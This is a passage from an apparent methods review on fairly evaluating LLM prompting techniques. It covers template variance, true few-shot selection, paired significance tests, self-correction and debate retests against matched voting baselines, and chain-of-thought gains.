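| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was the only one larger than luck would typically produce, and the only one that clearly carried over to new questions. Giummarra and colleagues give a quick estimate of the gain from luck by multiplying the standard error of the paired difference by $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. For SkillOpt on MATH-500, this gives 8.3 points, which is too high compared with the simulated 6.2. Multiplying by $a_{20}$ instead gives 6.3.

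A gain much larger than luck would produce can still fail to carry over to new questions. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA selection questions but lost 3.2 on the new ones. Sampling noise of the size seen with DeepSeek cannot explain this reversal, so the advice may have suited those particular selection questions. A gain that does carry over does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's improvement on MATH-500 mainly to final answers that were complete and in a form the scorer could read.

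### Comparing methods over the same templates

Papers that introduce prompting methods often use their own templates. Voronov and colleagues examined the papers behind several methods for classification tasks and found no template in common. Two of these methods, Calibration and Channel, change how the tester reads off the answer. Calibration corrects the label probabilities for the model's bias, while Channel reverses the usual calculation and computes how probable the input text is after each label. The paper that introduced Channel reported that the method beat Calibration, but the paper's templates may have been more favorable.

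For a fair comparison, Voronov and colleagues tested 21 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on SST-2, DBPedia, AG News and TREC, a dataset of questions labeled by the type of answer they call for. In each setting with demonstrations, they combined ten random templates with three random sets of examples, giving 30 runs. The templates varied in wording as well as separators, so an SST-2 label could follow "sentiment:" or complete the sentence "It was {}."

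Even for the largest models, the standard deviation across runs reached 35% of the average score. The table shows mean accuracy for Llama 2 13B with two demonstrations (standard deviations in brackets).

| Dataset | Plain prompting (%) | Channel (%) | Calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79 (17) | 82 (10) | 88 (9) |
| DBPedia | 40 (15) | 79 (6) | 83 (11) |
| AG News | 70 (15) | 76 (9) | 81 (5) |
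| TREC | 32 (9) | 35 (11) | 46 (11) |

On SST-2, Calibration's 9-point lead is about half the standard deviation of plain prompting, so a comparison based on one template could easily have shown the opposite result. Across models, plain prompting had the highest average on SST-2 more often than either alternative. But on DBPedia, Calibration doubled Llama 2 13B's score and had the highest average in 82.5% of the settings. Voronov and colleagues conclude that a lucky template can often explain the gains reported for advanced methods. Their results support this for SST-2 but not for Calibration on DBPedia.

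They also tested two ways of choosing demonstrations. ITM selects examples from which a trained model can best infer the task. z-ICL finds unlabeled sentences similar to the test sentence and gives them random labels. With plain prompting and four demonstrations, randomly chosen examples had the highest average for three quarters of the models on SST-2 and for all of them on TREC. ITM was best for 80% of the models on DBPedia and for all of them on AG News. z-ICL never had the highest average.

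Voronov and colleagues ran z-ICL and ITM with Channel because the original papers had done so. With z-ICL's published template, GPT-J scored 86% on SST-2, but it averaged 61% over ten random templates. But for ITM, random templates scored higher on average than the published one in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

The best templates carried over poorly between models, as they had in Sclar and colleagues' tests. Voronov and colleagues listed the ten best of 30 templates for each model and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared templates divided by the number in either list. The overlap would be about 0.2 by chance. Only a few pairs of models had an overlap above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. The average overlap between prediction methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.54.

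Voronov and colleagues suggest template ensembles, which average label probabilities across several prompt templates. On SST-2, an ensemble of five templates raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 83% to 95% with plain prompting and from 88% to 94% with Calibration, which removed Calibration's lead. On TREC, the ensemble increased Calibration's lead over plain prompting from 10 points to 15. Seleznyov and colleagues later found that averaging label probabilities this way lowered accuracy on small models.

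Most of the models in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Two newer instruction-tuned models gave similarly mixed results. For example, Calibration left Mistral 7B's score on SST-2 at 90% but raised its score on DBPedia from 64% to 91%. Seleznyov and colleagues provide the nearest newer comparison, but they tested remedies for format sensitivity and left out Channel, ITM and z-ICL. It is therefore unclear how these methods would rank on current models.

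### Labels that a real user would not have

Few-shot prompting is attractive because it needs only a handful of labeled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that researchers often used many more labels to choose their prompts. They reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for cases where the few given examples are the only labels available, even for choosing the prompt.

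They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3 175B, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. The facts were of 41 kinds, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. They chose a prompt by cross-validation on five labeled examples. For each prompt, they showed the model four examples, measured the probability it assigned to the answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tried a related method that scores each example using only the earlier ones.

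The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which Perez and colleagues had identified with held-out labels. Selection closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of picking a better-than-average prompt. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve results. Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen and scored the best prompt on the same 120 examples, which probably inflated its score somewhat, so the true gap may be smaller.

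Using validation labels to choose settings can also change which method appears better. ADAPET, a way of training a model on a few examples, reportedly averaged 77.3% on eight language tasks, ahead of two earlier methods, iPET (76.8%) and PET (74.1%). Its developers had used validation labels to choose some training settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 training examples, ADAPET averaged about 73%, below both earlier methods.

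Perez and colleagues want researchers to count every label that influenced a choice. If a "five-example" method used 500 labeled questions to select its prompt, competing methods should get the same 500 labels, which could be used to train an ordinary classifier.

### Giving both sides the same search

A researcher with enough labels should choose prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot memorize the questions used for selection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separate set still matters because the researcher's choice of prompt depends on those questions.

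Both sides of a comparison should also get the same number of attempts. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) compares trained classifiers with four prompted language models on recognizing 19 values in text. It tests each language model with the same four prompt styles and with one to 20 examples, then runs the version that did best on validation data once on the test set. Three models did best with a prompt that included short definitions and Qwen 2.5 7B did best with a direct question, so using one prompt for all four would have put at least one model at a disadvantage.

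A comparison can be unfair even with equal numbers of attempts if one side starts from a much worse prompt. Giummarra and colleagues started GEPA and SkillOpt from one-line prompts because neither program had improved on a hand-tuned prompt in a pilot. An hour of manual editing might therefore have improved the one-line prompts at least as much.

A researcher can run the method and the baseline on the same set of templates and compare their average scores, as with sets of demonstrations, instead of searching for the best prompt. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across templates, and a template's effect on the method is unrelated to its effect on the baseline. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points with five templates and 2.2 with ten. If good templates help both the method and the baseline, the standard deviation of the difference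 is smaller.

### A paired test on the same questions

When the method and the baseline answer the same questions, comparing only their totals wastes information. Suppose that the baseline gets 100 of 200 questions right and the method gets 110, with these results:

| | Method right | Method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 96 | 4 |
| Baseline wrong | 14 | 86 |

The 182 questions on which both sides got the same mark reveal nothing about the difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 18, of which the method fixed 14 and broke 4. If neither side were better, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur with probability

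$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{18}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = 0.031,$$

so the gain is significant at the usual 5% level. For larger counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation, with $b$ and $c$ as the numbers of questions that only one side got right:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the method had instead fixed 40 questions and broken 30, the totals would still be 110 and 100, but $\chi^2$ would be $81/70 = 1.16$ and $p$ about 0.28. A 5-point gain can therefore be good or poor evidence, depending on how many answers changed. With few questions, even a large gap may be weak evidence. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a 14.3-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with a $p$ value of 0.39. Those figures would fit a test of 28 questions in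 which the two models received different marks on 12, split 8 to 4.

McNemar's test compares the method and the baseline using one template for each, so it does not account for the choice of template. With several templates, the tester can average each question's marks across them, subtract the baseline's average from the method's, and analyze these differences. The unit of analysis has to be the question, because five templates applied to 200 questions give 1,000 marks but not 1,000 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent.

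Answers can also change between runs of the same prompt. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items twice with the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. Most of the other retested groups were much more stable. As with option order, a tester should therefore include an unchanged rerun.

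The same study includes 40 comparisons between prompts, and the researchers specified 28 of them in writing before the main test. At the 5% level, 40 comparisons would produce about two significant results by chance, so the researchers also adjusted the $p$ values for the number of tests. A prompting paper that tries many variants on many benchmarks needs the same adjustment.

### Reporting a distribution

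A full distribution over templates is more informative than a single score, but running 100 templates on all of MMLU would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary test. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval. It tests only a small sample of template and question pairs, balanced so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. It then estimates how likely template $i$ is to produce a right answer to question $j$. In its simplest form, the model is

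$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. If $\theta_i$ is 1, the chance of a right answer is 73% when $\beta_j$ is 0 and 50% when $\beta_j$ is 1. The fitted values fill in the untested pairs, which gives an estimated score for every template. On MMLU, this produced accurate estimates of the distribution over 100 templates for about the cost of two ordinary runs.

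Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median score across prompts as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Comparing these figures for a method and its baseline can show what kind of gain the method brings. If the method raises the 5th percentile from 40% to 55% but leaves the 95th at 65%, it improves results with bad prompts but not the results a good prompt can achieve.

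Estimating the extreme percentiles takes more data than estimating the median. The formula also assumes that a better template helps on every question, which conflicts with Sadrieh's results on individual examples. PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating average scores than to predicting particular answers.

In tests of 15 open models with 100 templates each, the gap between the best and worst template averaged about 10 points within a single MMLU subject for most models. The gap was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template. A 5-point gain in one subject is therefore more likely to come from a lucky template than the same gain on the whole benchmark.

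Repeated runs show a similar canceling of effects. For the Wharton School report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Writing "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the effects balanced out over the full set. They picked out the largest differences afterwards, but chance cannot explain a 60-point gap, because the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points with 100 independent runs per prompt.

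The scoring rule also affects the results. The models did best when a question counted as correct if at least 51 of the 100 answers were right. When all 100 had to be right, the models barely beat random guessing with most prompts. A method that only makes answers more consistent could therefore produce a large gain under the strict rule and none under the lenient one.

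## Prompting methods retested against a stronger baseline

Besides fair selection among templates, a matched baseline needs the same information and computation as the new method. Otherwise, the new method could have an unfair advantage because it tells the model more about the task or lets it answer more often. The information includes solved examples, requirements for the answer, and whether a first attempt was right. Neither method should use information that no real user would have. The baseline usually uses its calls or tokens for majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one.

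### GPT-3's examples against a reworded prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that its scores rose with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Many readers concluded that the model was learning the tasks from the examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples mainly showed the model which task to do. If so, a zero-shot prompt that leaves the task unclear is a weak baseline.

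"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" tested French-to-English translation, because a few example sentence pairs can hardly teach a model a language. Its "simple colon" prompt puts "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" on the next line. Another prompt presents the translation as the work of a masterful French translator. The table gives BLEU scores for two GPT-3 models of different sizes. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

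| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In OpenAI's format, ten examples raised the Babbage and Curie scores by 9.2 points each. Switching to the colon prompt without examples produced a gain 83% as large on Babbage and 159% as large on Curie. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised the scores by only 0.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. Adding a single example instead lowered both scores by more than 5 points, because the model sometimes treated it as part of a continuing story.

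Some of the few-shot gain may remain even when the baseline is a better zero-shot prompt. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many examples, and their reproductions of OpenAI's one-example runs fell 7 to 10 points short of the published scores, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. If the scores are compared directly anyway, the best reworded prompts achieve 53% and 69% of the published gain from 64 examples. The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot prompt understated GPT-3's translation ability, but it tested only that task and is weaker evidence about tasks in which the examples supply information the model lacks.

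### Self-correction with the answer key

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two published methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key to stop once an answer was right, so the model could not go on to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with and without the key on benchmarks including CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

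| Model and test | First answer (%) | With the key (%) | Without the key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Access to the answer key can raise scores even without any reasoning. Someone who is told that a first choice was wrong, and may pick two of the other four options at random, will find the right one half the time. On CommonSenseQA, such guessing would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, recovering 87% of the reported gain, and would raise GPT-4 to 91.0%, well above its score with self-correction.

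The comparison has to leave out the answer key, because a user who had it would not need the model. Without the key, the gains in these tests disappeared, partly because the models were poor at spotting their own mistakes. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge its own answers on GSM8K. It accepted 99.2% of the right ones but recognized only 15.6% of the wrong ones.

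### An instruction missing from the first prompt

Self-Refine, another method from 2023, reported a large gain on a writing task in which the model has to use 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the percentage that appear in its text. The first prompt had no clear instruction to use all of the concepts, but the feedback step had the model look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to include "*ALL* of the above concepts" to the first prompt and repeated the test on GPT-3.5.

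| First prompt | First answer (%) | After self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

In the rerun, self-correction gained 8.1 points and the added instruction gained 28.8, so the instruction's recovered share of the self-correction gain is 356%. When both self-correction and the baseline had the instruction, self-correction lowered the score by 6.7 points, even though it used seven calls and the baseline used one. The rerun still shows that a feedback step can partly make up for an incomplete request.

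Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning without outside feedback. A model that runs its code and reads the error messages gets new information it can use to fix mistakes.

### The defense of self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) objected in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the retest was unfair to the method. The retest's feedback prompt told the model to "find problems", which encourages a change even when the answer is right. They wrote neutral prompts, set the temperature to 0 and tested four models on up to six benchmarks.

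| Model | First answer (%) | "Find problems" prompts (%) | Neutral prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 74.8 |

The objection is right that the wording accounts for most of the damage in three of the four models. With a neutral prompt, the gain is about 1 point or less. This is close to one of the original results, in which Huang and colleagues merely asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer. After two rounds, its score fell by half a point on each test, or one question in 200. Llama-2 70B still lost about 20 points with the same wording, so a neutral prompt does not prevent a large loss in every model.

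Other results in the reply show that the extra calls improved accuracy very little. On CommonSenseQA, neutral self-correction raised GPT-3.5 from 75.92% to 76.00%, a gain of one question out of 1,221. In another run, where the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, self-correction that gave its reasons before its verdict raised the score from 75.35% to 75.92%. A first prompt that asked for reasoning reached the same 75.92% in one call. The main comparison does not include a majority vote over three replies, so it does not show whether self-correction beats the simplest use of the same computation.

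Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose average rose from 73.7% to 85.4%, but the baseline looks faulty. The model's first answers scored 74.5% on GSM8K, while the 3B model of the same family scored 85.2%. All three sets of feedback prompts, including the "find problems" set, then raised the 14B model's score to at least 86%. A formatting or parsing fault in the first answers would explain both results, and reading those answers would show whether there was one.

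### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets of about 100 questions each. The table averages the results over several models. In CoVe, the model checks its own draft, while RARR also searches for outside evidence.

| Test | Plain prompt (%) | Chain of thought (%) | CoVe (%) | Self-Refine (%) | RARR (%) |
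|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 18.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| MATH | 75.1 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction helps most on complex tasks and that simple chain-of-thought prompting is a competitive, more efficient alternative. On GSM8K, chain of thought achieved 95% of CoVe's gain. But it scored below the plain prompt on five of the seven datasets, so it is competitive only on some of them.

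The 22-point gain on GPQA is relative to an oddly low baseline. The plain prompt averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. Qwen2.5 72B scored 9.9% with it, and even the reasoning model o3-mini reached only 27.2%. Scores this low suggest that the scoring failed to recognize many answers, so some of the gain may come from replies that were easier to read.

Better evidence comes from a separate test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard datasets. CoVe fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and broke 7.5% of its right ones. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that a method fixes, $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks, and $a$ the accuracy of the first answers. Then

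$$\text{net gain} = f(1-a) - ba,$$

which is positive only if $a < f/(f+b)$. With CoVe's rates, the limit is 84%. A model that starts at 60% would gain 11.8 points, and one that starts at 95% would lose 5.1. This would help explain why self-correction did little for DeepSeek-V3, which began with high scores on most of the datasets. Real rates differ between models and tests, so the limit is only a rough guide.

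The main comparison again does not equalize computation. In a test of token use on 150 MATH problems, CoVe scored 75.0% with an average of 2,019 tokens, and the plain prompt scored 68.5% with 791. Two plain replies would use fewer tokens than one CoVe answer, and three would use slightly more, but the main results include no majority vote. RARR also has the advantage of search results, which the plain prompt lacks.

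### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The 2023 paper that introduced the method compared three debating copies with a vote over three independent replies, although three copies produce nine replies if each answers three times. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the original prompts. A single reply scored 76.7%.

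| Replies per question | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

At nine replies, debate gained 6.3 points over a single reply and voting gained 11.5, a recovered share of 183%.

Voting works because a model's mistakes vary more than its right answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer is right 65% of the time with three independent replies and 73% of the time with nine. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over nine replies lowers that to 27%. When many different wrong answers are possible, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it is the most common.

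Debate weakens this effect because each later reply depends on earlier ones. *Reasoning in Token Economies* reports that when six copies of GPT-3.5 debated, their answers became less varied with every round. In the paper's main comparison, each method could use 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting beat both debate and Reflexion on four of five datasets and did about as well as they did on the fifth, HotpotQA.

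Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, matched the information in the prompts instead. They compared a single GPT-3.5 reply with several forms of discussion, with and without a solved example. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning tests.

| Method | No example (%) | With an example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Debate, three copies | 71.7 | 73.9 |
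| Group discussion, six copies | 70.8 | 74.5 |

Debate beat the single reply by 4.3 points without the example but trailed it by 1.8 points with the example, even though the single reply used far less computation. Debate may therefore help a user who has no good example to offer. Two of the three tests had only 100 questions, so small gaps between the methods are weak evidence. On the third, a logic test with 460 questions, group discussion still led by 1.3 points with the example.

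### Debate on newer models

Later retests of debate mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's gain to voting, which alone raised Qwen2.5 7B's average over seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy on StrategyQA, a question-answering test, fell as agents debated for more rounds before voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was slightly ahead on average in open models, with many wins and losses canceling out.

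The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 open models on 100 questions per benchmark. It used small models because stronger ones leave too little room for improvement on such tests. Debate and voting each used nine replies.

| Test | One reply (%) | Debate (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
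| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Across the four tests, voting's average gain was 110% of debate's, though the difference was statistically significant only on CommonSenseQA. Across 80 teams that mixed different models, debate also scored 1.0 point below a vote among the same models.

A retest has to run the method as carefully as the baseline. Debate at first appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points, but Ferreira and colleagues then found that long debate transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Correcting this brought the two methods level. The parser also needed care, because debaters quote one another, and a rule that takes the first answer in a reply may record a quoted answer instead of the debater's own.

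Debate does win some matched comparisons. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten calls per item on a task that requires inferring product attributes from indirect clues. Debate scored 87.9%, voting 86.7% and a single reply 85.7%. Voting therefore achieved 45% of debate's gain over a single reply, leaving debate 1.2 points ahead. The winning debate had two agents and five rounds, while versions with more agents and two rounds scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so some of the lead may come from picking the best-scoring setup.

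The evidence on the latest commercial models comes from opinion questions, which have no right answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) put 50 survey questions to committees of two or three members, including several versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions to be hostile produced plenty of stated disagreement, but the members' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. If committees behaved this way on factual questions, their final vote would differ little from a vote on their first answers. Qian also cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which the best method at equal cost depended on the size of the budget.

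### When a method that costs more is a fair improvement

Whether two prompting methods use equal computation depends on how it is measured. Suppose that a question takes 100 tokens and each reply 300, and that three copies of a model debate for three rounds, rereading the whole transcript each time. Nine independent replies require 900 tokens of input and 2,700 of output. Debate produces the same amount of output but requires 9,000 tokens of input. Both methods make nine calls, but debate uses 3.25 times as many tokens in total, close to the 3.4 times that Ferreira and colleagues measured. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, debate costs 1.6 times as much. A claim that two methods use equal computation should therefore state the number of calls, the number of tokens and the price.

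Comparing methods at a single matched budget can also mislead, because they improve at different rates as the budget grows. The tester should plot accuracy against cost for both sides. A more expensive method is a fair improvement if it reaches an accuracy that the baseline cannot reach with the same budget. Tree-of-Thoughts, which has a model propose partial solutions, rate them and drop the weak ones, did this in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. It was tested on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, it solved 76% of 100 puzzles at a cost of about $160, while voting leveled off far below that, even with 100 samples per puzzle. When GPT-3.5 rated the steps instead, Tree-of-Thoughts still solved 72% and the cost fell to $34. The score collapsed when the ratings were random, so the rating step contributed to the gain. But when GPT-3.5 both proposed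 and rated the steps, voting did better than Tree-of-Thoughts.

Extra computation can also be fair when it provides information that a real user could have, such as the results of running a program. The baseline should then have the same tool. If a method uses test failures to repair code, the baseline can generate several programs and keep one that passes those tests. Voting requires answers that can match, so it does not suit essays or other free text. For these, a fair baseline could generate as many drafts as the method does and have the same model choose one.

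## How much of the chain-of-thought gain is real

Chain-of-thought prompting is probably the most cited prompting method. Two papers from 2022 reported that it roughly tripled or quadrupled scores on math word problems. Both used a baseline that had to answer immediately, so the share of the gain that a matched baseline recovers depends mainly on whether it can also write out steps.

### Eight worked examples

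In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved math problems as demonstrations. The baseline prompt gave only the answer to each problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt showed the steps before the answer. For a problem in which someone with 5 tennis balls buys 2 cans of 3, the steps are that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of word problems that need fewer steps.

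| Model | GSM8K, answer only (%) | GSM8K, steps first (%) | SVAMP, answer only (%) | SVAMP, steps first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 76.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 69.4 | 79.0 |

The strongest models gained the most from chain-of-thought prompting, and far more on the harder test. Small models did worse with it. LaMDA 8B, for example, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K.

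The gains in arithmetic are unlikely to come from a lucky prompt. Three people wrote the worked steps independently, and Wei and colleagues also drew three random sets of examples from GSM8K's training data, whose solutions were written by crowd workers. Every version beat the baseline by a large margin. In preliminary tests, the baseline still scored lower when its demonstrations were doubled from 8 to 16. In some tasks, though, the size of the gain depended on who wrote the steps. On Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, the score was 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's, against a baseline of 50.0%.

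Worked solutions also contain more information than bare answers, so a baseline matched for information must include them too. Wei and colleagues ran such a baseline by moving the steps in each demonstration to after the answer. The prompt contained the same eight solutions, but the model had to answer before writing any steps. It scored about the same as the ordinary baseline, so the extra information alone accounts for almost none of the gain.

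### One sentence and a second call

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the demonstrations and used one sentence. Their main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The method calls the model twice. The prompt for the first call is:

```
Q: [question]
A: Let's think step by step.
```

The model continues with its working. The second call repeats all of this text and asks for the answer in a form that a parser can read:

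```
Q: [question]
A: Let's think step by step. [the model's working]
Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is
```

The baseline makes one call with this prompt:

```
Q: [question]
A: The answer (arabic numerals) is
```

In both conditions, the parser takes the first number in the model's final output. The sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM 540B improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. On CommonSenseQA, however, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

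### Is the direct-answer prompt a fair baseline?

Kojima and colleagues' baseline prompt stops mid-sentence, so the model has to write the number next. Whether this is fair depends on the claim. Showing that writing out steps helps requires a baseline without them. This one is a good control because it uses the same model and questions, with nearly the same answer prompt and parser.

They also claim more broadly that simple prompts may uncover untapped abilities in language models. A low baseline score is poor evidence that an ability was hidden, because the baseline lets the model write only the final number. A person solving a GSM8K problem would normally write down intermediate results, and many people would fail if they couldn't.

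The recovered share depends on the baseline. The next table shows this for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, with each alternative in turn as the matched baseline for the reported gain of 61.0 points.

| Alternative baseline | Accuracy (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after "The answer is" | 22.7 | 8 |
| Direct answer after eight solved examples | 33.8 | 26 |
| Two calls, "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 | 0 |
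| Two calls, "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 | −4 |
| Two calls, "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 | 2 |
| Two calls, "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 | 46 |
| Two calls, "Let's think" | 57.5 | 65 |
| Two calls, "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 | 93 |
| Two calls, "First," | 77.3 | 98 |

The restaurant sentence gives the model the same two calls and the same room to write as the chain-of-thought method but produces none of the gain, so the extra room and second call do not explain it. The result also suggests that text-davinci-002 seldom worked through the problem unasked. This is the closest test of the model's default behavior, but it is imperfect because an odd remark may distract the model from the question.

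The phrases with high recovered shares all ask for some kind of reasoning, and "Let's think step by step" is one of several that work. It beats "First," by about eight questions out of 600. Wording still matters, since someone who had tried only "The answer is after the proof." would have reported a gain of 28 points instead of 61.

### How written steps add computation

There is good reason to expect a real effect. A transformer, the type of network used in these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a model has 80 layers and answers at once, it has only those 80 layers of sequential computation between the end of the question and the start of its answer, however hard the question is. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but that helps little when every step of a problem needs the result of the one before.

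Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. If the model writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes new input to the first layer, and the next step can use it. With 100 written tokens, the model can run up to 8,000 layers in sequence before it begins its answer.

Theorists have made the argument precise. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that need a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input is. If it writes out steps and reads them back, it can do a computation whose length grows with the number of steps. For example, a model can follow five cups through a series of swaps of any length by writing down their positions after each swap. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can do this for every length of series without written steps.

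These theorems establish what a network could compute with suitable weights, but not whether a trained model uses its written steps in this way. A GSM8K problem also has only a handful of steps, which a deep network might manage in a single pass. The theory makes a real gain plausible, but experiments are needed to confirm it.

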